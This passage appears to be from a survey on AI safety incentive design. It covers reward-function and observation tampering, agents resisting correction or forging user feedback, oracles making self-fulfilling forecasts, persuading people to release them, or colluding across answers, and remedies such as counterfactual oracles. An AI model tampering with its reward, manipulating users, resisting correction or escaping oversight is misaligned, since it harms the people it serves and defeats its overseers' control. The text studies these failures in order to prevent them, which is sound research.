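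One partial fix is to penalize bad conduct in the reward function. If walking over the tiles brings a penalty, a TI-ignoring agent will avoid them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open whether anyone could specify such penalties reliably in a more complex world. Another option is to mix the two designs, so that an agent foresees changes in one component and ignores changes in another. But to protect itself from attackers while staying open to its user's changes, the agent must be able to tell which changes come from the user.

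### Three arrows that have to be missing

The result for TI-ignoring agents depends on three assumptions, and each of them removes an arrow from the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In the diagram, no arrow runs from Θ_t to a later state. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function and react to it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point to open-source game theory, which studies programs that can inspect one another's code, and where changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good contract. If the diagram includes an arrow from Θ2 to S3, the path A1 → Θ2 → S3 → R3¹ gives even a TI-ignoring agent a reason to tamper, for example to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise.

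The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that the agent learns nothing new about how the world will develop by reading its settings. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the intended reward function, Θ*, to the states. If a user who wants diamonds were also moving diamonds closer to the goal area, the agent could learn something about where the diamonds will be from a change in the settings. It would then benefit from reading future settings and have a reason to make them more informative, perhaps by pressing the user for an early update.

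Finally, the reward must be state-based. It may depend on the rocks and diamonds, but not on what the reward function itself has become, so there is no arrow from Θ2 to R2¹ or R3¹. A reward function that penalized any change to itself would break this assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider such a penalty as an easy way to prevent dangerous self-modification. They argue that it is unnecessary and would discourage useful modifications, such as one that saves computation while leaving behavior almost unchanged. It may be hard to write a penalty that permits only useful modifications. The penalty would also restore the agent's reason to resist correction, this time through the direct path A1 → Θ2 → R2¹.

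The 2016 paper makes similar assumptions under the name modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on which modifications it has made. The diagram separates the ways this can fail, so a designer can check them one at a time.

### Where the idea came from

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goals, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. Although Schmidhuber doesn't use the term, the program is a current-reward-function optimizer that foresees the effects of changing its utility function.

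Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In the diagrams, this drive is represented by the path from A1 through Θ2 and A2.

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modeled agents whose actions can change their own future program. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also considered environments that can read and rewrite the agent's code. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes Omohundro's argument, showing that an agent of a certain kind has an optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. But a policy that does modify the agent could be equally good by the agent's standards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues ruled this out by defining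 agents for which every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying.

They also distinguished two ways of predicting the future. A "realistic" prediction accounts for how a modification will change the agent's later actions, while an "ignorant" one assumes that the agent will keep following its original policy. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent predicts realistically and scores the future by its current utility function. By that standard, the TI-ignoring agent is a faulty design. But a theorem that an agent will preserve its goals is reassuring only if those goals were right to begin with. The later work judges the TI-ignoring agent more favorably because it also considers changes that the user wants to make.

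### A test with neural networks

For years, the idea remained largely theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built it into standard deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from stored experiences that each record a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the reward in a new experience differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then simulates both copies and scores their behavior using the agent's current reward estimates. The method discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores worse.

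One test was a variant of rocks and diamonds. Each diamond in the goal area adds 1 to the reward per step and each rock subtracts 1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The agent first trains in a version without the switch to learn the task. Once the switch is available, an ordinary learner exploits it. Over ten runs, the agent with the check performed about as well as one trained directly on the true reward. The comparison had to begin from the gridworld's initial state because nothing could remove a rock from the goal area, and comparisons made after one was there always gave the same result.

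A simpler method did as well in this gridworld. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the first stage of training, dropped the check, and let the agent keep learning from the frozen model's rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of their seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a task where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut while its supervisor is away. The frozen model had not captured the true reward in that task, and the agent with the check did much better. The rocks-and-diamonds result therefore supports scoring behavior by an untampered reward function, but not the claim that the agent also needs to forecast its own changes.

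The method resembles a TI-considering agent, since it predicts how a change would affect later behavior and rejects changes that look bad by present standards. It also shares that agent's weakness. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences, because the check may discard the experiences that would have corrected the model.

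## Learning rewards the agent cannot influence, and protecting the reward's inputs

An agent that plans with its current reward function either resists corrections or plans as if they will never come. Another kind of agent expects corrections and plans for them but gains nothing by influencing them, because it treats each correction as evidence about a reward function that its actions cannot change.

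Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process with this property uninfluenceable. In their framework, a learning process is a rule P(R | h), which gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent's policy shapes the history and the history determines what the agent learns, so the diagram has a path policy → history → R. The process is uninfluenceable if R can instead depend only on the environment, μ, without changing any of the probabilities:

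P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent then learns about its reward function only by finding out which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer. Banking is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and medicine is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the parents are certain to agree, the child only discovers a fact by asking, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. They call this kind of process riggable. The child follows the same rule in both cases, so whether one can remove the path from policy to reward function depends on the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

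Requiring only that the agent cannot shift the average outcome is too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the reward functions for the two sides. Each reward function still has probability one half, but the program now earns reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

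### Feedback as evidence

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is direct learning. The reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* is the intended reward function, which the agent never observes. In the diagram, feedback from the user, D1, D2 and D3, replaces the row of changeable settings. The arrows that matter are:

- Θ* → R1, R2 and R3, since the user's real preferences determine the reward
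- Θ* → D1, D2 and D3, since the feedback reflects those preferences
- A1 → D2 and A2 → D3, since the agent's actions affect what feedback it gets
- dotted links D1 → A1 and D2 → A2, since the agent reads the feedback before it acts

No arrow leads into Θ*, so the agent cannot change its reward function. It can still affect the feedback, and one path through the feedback, A1 → D2 → A2 → S3 → R3, reaches a reward. This path runs through the agent's later action, so changing the feedback benefits the agent only if the change helps it act better by the standard of Θ*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about Θ*. This result assumes that the same three arrows are missing as before, with the feedback in place of the changeable settings.

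In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the right objects. It would not learn from a source it knew to be unreliable.

Estimating Θ* from the feedback so far and scoring every plan by that estimate is a natural programming shortcut, but it produces a TI-ignoring agent rather than a direct learner. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn during each plan and score the plan accordingly.

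The arrows also do not specify two probability distributions that affect what the agent learns. The prior, P(Θ*), is what the agent believes about the user's preferences at the start. The likelihood is the probability of each piece of feedback, given those preferences and the agent's action. Because the agent never observes Θ* or its true reward, it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, so the designer has to supply it.

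For example, suppose the user wants diamonds, but the prior probability is only 1% for diamonds and 99% for rocks. Under the likelihood, each message from the user is right 90% of the time. One message asking for diamonds raises their probability to about 8%, a second to 45% and a third to 88%. If the penalty for a wrong delivery equals the reward for a right one, the agent keeps delivering rocks through the first two corrections.

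A bad likelihood can be worse, because it can give the agent an incentive to forge messages from the user if it is able to. With a correct likelihood, the agent learns nothing from a forged message, since the message would arrive whatever the user wanted. The diagram is the same if the designer's likelihood instead treats every message as the user's own, but the agent then expects to learn as much from forging a message as from asking. It will forge one if that takes fewer steps, and then believe it.

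### What the reward function would have been

The other construction uses a counterfactual reward function. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent has to maximize whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can write its own first. But if the agent has to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

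To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a fixed policy, π_safe, that involves little interference with the user. The agent then optimizes the reward function that the process would have produced if π_safe had chosen the actions. The diagram is a twin network, with one copy of the world for the agent's actions and another for those of π_safe. Write Θ̃_t for the reward settings in the π_safe copy. The reward is

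R_t = R(S_t; Θ̃_t)

It scores the actual state by the counterfactual settings, Θ̃_t. No path leads from the agent's actions to Θ̃_t. The agent uses the actual settings, Θ_t, only as evidence about Θ̃_t, but this leaves the path A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3. As in direct learning, the agent may therefore have an incentive to make its evidence more informative.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, let π_safe walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the settings can predict that they would have rewarded diamonds under π_safe, so it collects diamonds.

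Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent's reward function is an even mixture of the two careers until it asks, and then it adopts the first answer it receives. For the counterfactual agent, π_safe goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows the reward each agent's best policy earns for each answer the mother might give.

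| What the agents know about the answers | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either career | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

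In the second case, the standard agent avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless to it. If it doesn't ask, it values the money at half of 10 and calculates its own reward as 4.9. The counterfactual agent's advantage comes partly from the scoring, because the experimenters used that agent's objective to score both agents. If π_safe had gone to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The standard agent's failures are more informative, because they show an agent giving up reward to hear an answer it already knows, or avoiding an answer that would lower its expected reward.

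A counterfactual agent needs a hand-written likelihood less. If the user's updates work the same way in both copies of the world, the agent can learn from experience how the user would have reacted to π_safe, though the pseudocode in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues still starts from a prior over Θ*. However, the agent may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under π_safe, such as an instruction to stop when the agent's own digging uncovers a gas pipe.

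Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### The incentive to find out more

Both constructions leave the agent with an incentive to gain information, which designers often want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a household robot that estimates whether a question is worth asking. The robot samples possible user preferences, simulates how a user with those preferences would answer, and recalculates the value of its plans after each simulated answer.

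The same calculation can favor harmful means. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. Suppose the agent gains 1 for delivering the right object and loses 1 for the wrong one, and thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be right. A polite question that gets the right answer nine times in ten is worth 0.8, and an interrogation that always gets it is worth 1. The agent will interrogate unless it expects interrogation to harm the user by at least 0.2 more than asking does. Asking and interrogating use the same path in the diagram, A1 → D2 → A2 → S3 → R3, so they can be distinguished only by their rewards.

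### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops the best-known form of direct learning. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human observes its value. The robot learns about θ by watching the human, and there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

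Since the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behavior, and starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely, would infer that θ is somewhere below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

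Reward modeling separates learning the reward from learning how to act. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a user's feedback trains a reward model, and the model's outputs are the rewards for a reinforcement learning agent. The reward model and the agent are trained at the same time.

In 2019, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues compared cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with reward modeling and found that the main difference is how the human's preferences, Θᴴ, reach the reward, R. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a direct arrow Θᴴ → R. In reward modeling, the path is Θᴴ → D → R, because the reward model computes the reward from past feedback, D. The agent's actions affect the feedback, so the reward-modeling diagram also contains the path A1 → D1 → R2. This path does not pass through any later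 action of the agent, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, and an agent could get more reward by fooling the person who provides it.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has no such path, but it breaks one of the assumptions behind direct learning. The human's actions serve as feedback but also change the state of the world, which creates the path A1 → S2 → Aᴴ2 → S3 → R3, where Aᴴ2 is the human's action at step 2. The robot may therefore have a reason to influence the human's actions as well as learn from them, for instance to get help with the work. The human's true preferences still determine whether this influence increases the robot's reward.

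Leike and colleagues object that the scheme replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. They also doubt the assumption that people can observe their own θ, since a person who could might simply write it down for the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the likelihood from the assumption that the human acts more or less rationally to achieve the task, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted.

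Researchers had previously solved such games only in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant is not told the goal. It uses a neural network to predict rewards and human actions, and searches through possible futures before acting. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the goal structure and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

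This is good evidence that the computation is feasible, but weaker evidence about the direct arrow from preferences to reward. In training, the program drew each goal from a collection of houses, so it could compute the true reward while hiding the goal from the assistant. Nobody can do that with a real person's values. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that an accurate model of human behavior is essential, and such a model is the same thing as the likelihood.

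### Preferences that change

Direct learning also assumes that no arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ*. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reject this assumption because people's preferences change, sometimes through interactions with AI systems. One of the eight objectives in the paper's comparison closely resembles a counterfactual reward function. This objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing.

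Under this objective, a system gains nothing by making a person easier to please, but it can still influence them harmfully. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would never become one without encouragement, and would hate it if he did. The preferences he would have without the system favor poetry, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there, although each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The change in his preferences can be a side effect that gains the system nothing, and an instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects.

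All eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms for learning to assist in a milder case, where preferences may change from round to round. It also proves fundamental limits in the adaptive setting, where later preferences can respond to earlier play.

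### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

Even a correct reward function that nobody can alter gives the wrong reward if its information is false. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model this by giving the agent and the reward function an observation instead of the full state:

O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t)

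Here Θᴼ_t describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some changes in this relationship are harmless, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. Reward-input tampering means pushing the relationship outside the range the designer intended. The diagram admits an incentive to do so through the path A1 → Θᴼ2 → O2 → R2.

In the gridworld example, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, which stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes them all.

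An agent that needs its observations to find its way around has less reason to tamper with them. In the diagram, this need appears as a path from O_t through the agent's next action to later rewards. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera without blinding itself, so the incentive to tamper is stronger. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks might learn and preserve care for others, includes two small test cases of input tampering, one with a falsified report and one with a hidden observation.

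### Histories and beliefs

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some reward function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the fake-diamond gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function has to detect success however the agent achieves it.

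The diagram does not show the benefit of this remedy. The path through Θᴼ to the reward remains, and the reward gains arrows from past actions and observations. The protection comes entirely from the function that maps a history to a number. A history-based reward also cannot prevent reward-function tampering by itself, because the original function cannot penalize the agent after another has replaced it.

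Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead has a predictive model, which condenses the history into a belief state. If the agent tapes pictures over its lens, it can still track where the real diamonds are, so a reward computed from its beliefs need not rise.

The agent may then have an incentive to influence its predictive model. Suppose one model writes 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers in a fixed order would then reward the opposite behavior, even though the world had not changed. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world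 only through the agent's actions.

That result covers tampering with the model, but the observations still affect the beliefs, which still determine the reward. The combined diagram of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues still contains the path A1 → Θᴼ2 → O2 → B2 → R2, where B2 is the belief state. Belief-based rewards solve the input problem only if the reward function decodes the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out belief states that the reward function decodes incorrectly. Correct decoding is hard to achieve if the belief state is the internal state of a neural network.

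The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. For a model trained to predict observations, tracking real diamonds is useful only if they might come into view again. In the gridworld they might, because the pictures can come off. If the pictures were permanent, the model could predict everything the agent would ever see without representing the diamonds behind them.

### Current values and hidden variables

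All these remedies except history-based rewards keep a sensitive variable off the paths that the agent optimizes, using one or both of two methods. One is to evaluate the future with the variable's current value, as agents do when they plan with the current reward function or, under belief-based rewards, with the current predictive model. This causes time-inconsistency (TI), so the designer must choose between a TI-considering agent and a TI-ignoring one.

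The other method is to make the reward depend on a hidden variable the agent cannot influence, such as the user's true preferences or the reward function that would have existed under π_safe. The agent can then prepare for several possible objectives, which may make it more careful about side effects. But hidden variables are harder to specify, and the agent needs much more computation because it has to predict what it would learn under every plan it considers.

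Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining the two. The agent learns about a hidden reward function but plans as if its present learning process will never change, so it has no reason to protect that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which makes the agent an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

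## Counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual reward function scores an agent by settings that its actions could not have influenced. The same idea works for systems that only answer questions, which AI safety researchers call oracles. An oracle can affect the world only through its answers, which makes it seem safer than a robot, but it may still be able to make its own forecasts come true because people act on what they read.

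### Self-fulfilling prophecies

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that comes true because people believe it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system predicting that a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the system, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then earns full reward for an accurate forecast.

In the diagram, the answer, A, is a square, the later state of the world, W, is a circle, and the reward, R, is a diamond. The question is a circle with a dotted link to A and an arrow to R. The other arrows are:

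- A → R and W → R, since the reward depends on whether the answer matches what happened
- A → W, since people read the answer and react to it

The path A → W → R means the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the world. The direct arrow A → R is harmless by itself, because any reward for accuracy has to depend on the answer.

Suppose someone asks whether a firm will fail this year, and the oracle can answer "fails" or "survives". It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If nobody reads the answer, the firm fails with probability 0.3.

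| Answer | Probability that the firm fails once people read it | Expected reward, scored on what happens | Expected reward, scored on the unread world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fails" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "Survives" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An ordinary oracle is scored on what actually happens, so it answers "fails", which raises its expected reward by 0.1 but triples the firm's risk of failure. Keeping the answer "fails" while the firm acts as it would have after "survives" lowers the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.2, which confirms the incentive. If reading "survives" cut the risk of failure to 0.05, the ordinary oracle would give that answer instead, although the diagram's arrows would be the same.

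The problem remains when an oracle is asked for a probability. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that classical scoring rules may not be proper when the forecast influences the outcome.

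*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, that number becomes the actual probability of success. Under squared error, a common scoring rule, both forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.09. The oracle can therefore choose between likely failure and likely success for the founder without losing accuracy.

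Some experimental evidence suggests that people move toward a machine's forecasts. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because the participants changed their behavior. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The arrow A → W is therefore realistic, though its strength depends on the forecast. This AI followed a fixed policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system would learn to exploit the effect.

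### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, and that the oracle would get the highest possible reward for escaping. An oracle that always shuts down before anyone reads its answer would have no reason to give that answer, but also no reason to give a useful one.

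Their counterfactual oracle gets around this by erasing some of its answers at random. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The oracle commits to an answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase it.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

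Let F be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

The oracle's reward can be nonzero only when I_E is 1, so it chooses the best answer for those cases, which is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. The answer cannot change this value, because nobody reads it when there is an erasure. Escaping would not increase the oracle's reward, because it could escape only in cases where the reward is already 0.

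Suppose the system erases one in a hundred answers about the firm. "Survives" has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, and "fails" has 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The erasure rate scales both expected rewards equally, so the oracle prefers "survives" however rare erasures are.

The scheme works only for questions that the automated system can settle without help from anyone who has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs.

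They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23, and so on down to 0. If people see the forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. An ordinary oracle would have an incentive to find that number, unlike the counterfactual oracle.

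### Two copies of the world

To show why the incentive disappears, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use a twin network, as in the diagram for counterfactual reward functions. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced such networks in 1994 for answering counterfactual questions. Here, people read the oracle's answer in one copy of the world but not in the other, and the two copies share the same background terms. Write W for the actual world and W̃ for the unread one. The arrows are:

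- A → W, since people react to the answer in the actual world
- A → R and W̃ → R, since the reward compares the answer with the unread world
- background → W and background → W̃, since everything else is the same in both copies

The answer A still influences the actual world W, but no arrow leads from W to the reward R. The reward depends instead on W̃, the world in which nobody reads the answer, and A has no arrow to W̃. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on either W or W̃, under any choice of parameters.

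Suppose the background term shared by the firm and its twin is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that measures how robust the firm is. The firm fails if this number is below 0.3 when nobody reads a forecast, below 0.9 when people read "fails", and below 0.2 when they read "survives". If the number is 0.5 and the oracle answers "fails", the actual firm fails but its twin, where nobody reads the forecast, survives, so the oracle earns nothing. The same happens for every number between 0.3 and 0.9, the range in which the forecast causes the failure. If the number is 0.25 and the oracle answers "survives", the forecast saves the firm, but the oracle again earns nothing because the twin fails.

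Once people have read a forecast about a firm, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had gone unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke address this by erasing some forecasts at random before anyone reads them, so that the unread outcome is sometimes observed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead proposes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its plan. With random erasures, E(F | E) equals the average outcome in the world where nobody reads the forecast only if the random draw is independent of the firm's prospects. If operators erased mainly the forecasts about healthy firms, the oracle would learn to be too optimistic.

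Everitt, Ortega and colleagues draw the training procedure as two diagrams. In "read mode", people read the answer A and the reward R is always 0, so no arrows point into R. In "reward mode", nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow A → W. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it.

The result depends on drawing two modes or two worlds. A single diagram would have a circle E for the erasure, with arrows from E to W and R. It would also need both A → W and W → R, because the answer affects the world in some episodes and the world affects the reward in others. By the graph test, this diagram admits an incentive to control the world, even though there is none, because the answer has no effect on the world whenever the reward depends on the world. That fact is contained in the functions at W and R, so the graph test, which uses only the arrows,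 cannot detect it.

### Supervised learning and short lists of answers

Ordinary supervised learning also removes the path A → W → R. A system that learns to label photographs trains on labels that people wrote without seeing its answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that after training, such a system continues to act as if its answers had no effect on the labels, whether or not they do. An oracle trained on old records of firms that nobody had made forecasts about would learn the failure rate of 0.3 and answer "survives". But leaving out the arrow assumes that the oracle's answers did not affect its training data. If the developers keep training the oracle on recent firms whose investors have read its forecasts, the path returns.

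Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that a counterfactual oracle is supervised learning with extra safeguards. The labels must be independent of the oracle's output, the oracle never stops learning, and training episodes are chosen at random. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano stresses that this random choice happens after the system decides. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot treat training questions differently from real ones. Training on old data doesn't guarantee this, since conditions may have changed. A diagram of a single question doesn't show this advantage, which comes from how and when training episodes are chosen.

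Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more recent version of the supervised approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that every update depends only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's prior beliefs, so published answers and their effects never become training signals. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can forecast what will happen after people read its answer. A separate guardrail withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof assumes that such predictors are rare and that training does not favor them.

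Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, keeps the causal path from the oracle's answer to its reward. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. The design's safety depends on limiting the oracle to a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the companies on a stock exchange, and on none of those answers being able to persuade anyone to release it.

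This oracle can handle questions whose answers have to be tried out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking which research project to fund, then funding both the oracle's choice and another picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turned out, which people can judge subjectively. A counterfactual oracle couldn't learn from this procedure, because nobody would know which project it had chosen.

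Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. The oracle in the firm example has only two possible answers, and it still answers "fails". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The question about the firm does not have this property. If the oracle says nothing, "survives" is more likely to be correct, but "fails" gets the highest reward once people read the answer.

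| Design | Path A → W → R | Answer about the firm | Source of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | present | "fails" | none |
| Supervised learning on old records | absent | "survives" | labels made without the oracle's influence |
| Counterfactual oracle | absent | "survives" | reward only for unread answers |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | present | "fails" | a short list of harmless answers |

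The diagram distinguishes the counterfactual oracle from the low-bandwidth oracle, but it does not show how the low-bandwidth oracle differs from an ordinary oracle that can write any answer. These last two have the same graph, because the list of permitted answers is the set of values that A can take, which is specified in the model rather than the graph. Comparing only the graphs would therefore wrongly suggest that limiting the answers makes no difference.

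Combining safe answers can also make an unsafe one. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are harmless, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. One could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people can check only the complete answer, the oracles could collude, each supplying half of a dangerous message.

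### Objections to counterfactual oracles

In 2019, a commenter on the work of Everitt, Kumar and colleagues objected that counterfactual oracles do not fix the incentive. The argument that they do depends on the assumptions that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring system and that this system measures the right quantity. The commenter thought it dangerous to rely on such engineering, because it tends to produce safety measures that nobody sees how to break but that may still fail. Everitt agreed that the argument is valid only under those assumptions.

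The twin network does not show this weakness because it includes scoring in the arrow A → R. If the oracle can tamper with the scoring system, drawing that system as a separate node, G, reveals the path A → G → R. This is reward-function tampering again, and keeping people from reading the answer does nothing to stop it.

When Alex Turner raised a similar objection, Wei Dai proposed keeping the scoring system very simple. It would store the answer in a protected place until someone had independently produced the correct label, then calculate the distance between the two. Turner compared this to keeping a dangerous system in a box, since one would still be running a system that looks for ways to do harm. Wei Dai then conceded that an oracle might also try to change the label itself. A simple scoring system does leave less to attack, but this is a claim about security that the missing path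 from W to R does not support.

The diagram also covers only one question at a time. Suppose the oracle optimizes for rewards on later questions too. People's reactions to today's answer shape the world in which they will ask tomorrow's question, and the oracle may earn a reward for tomorrow's answer if a random draw erases it. This creates a path from today's answer through the actual world to a later reward, so the oracle might bankrupt the firm today because a bankrupt firm's fate is easy to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by ending the episode after each answer, so that only the present question counts. This does not guarantee that training produces an oracle that ignores later rewards.

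#### Several oracles

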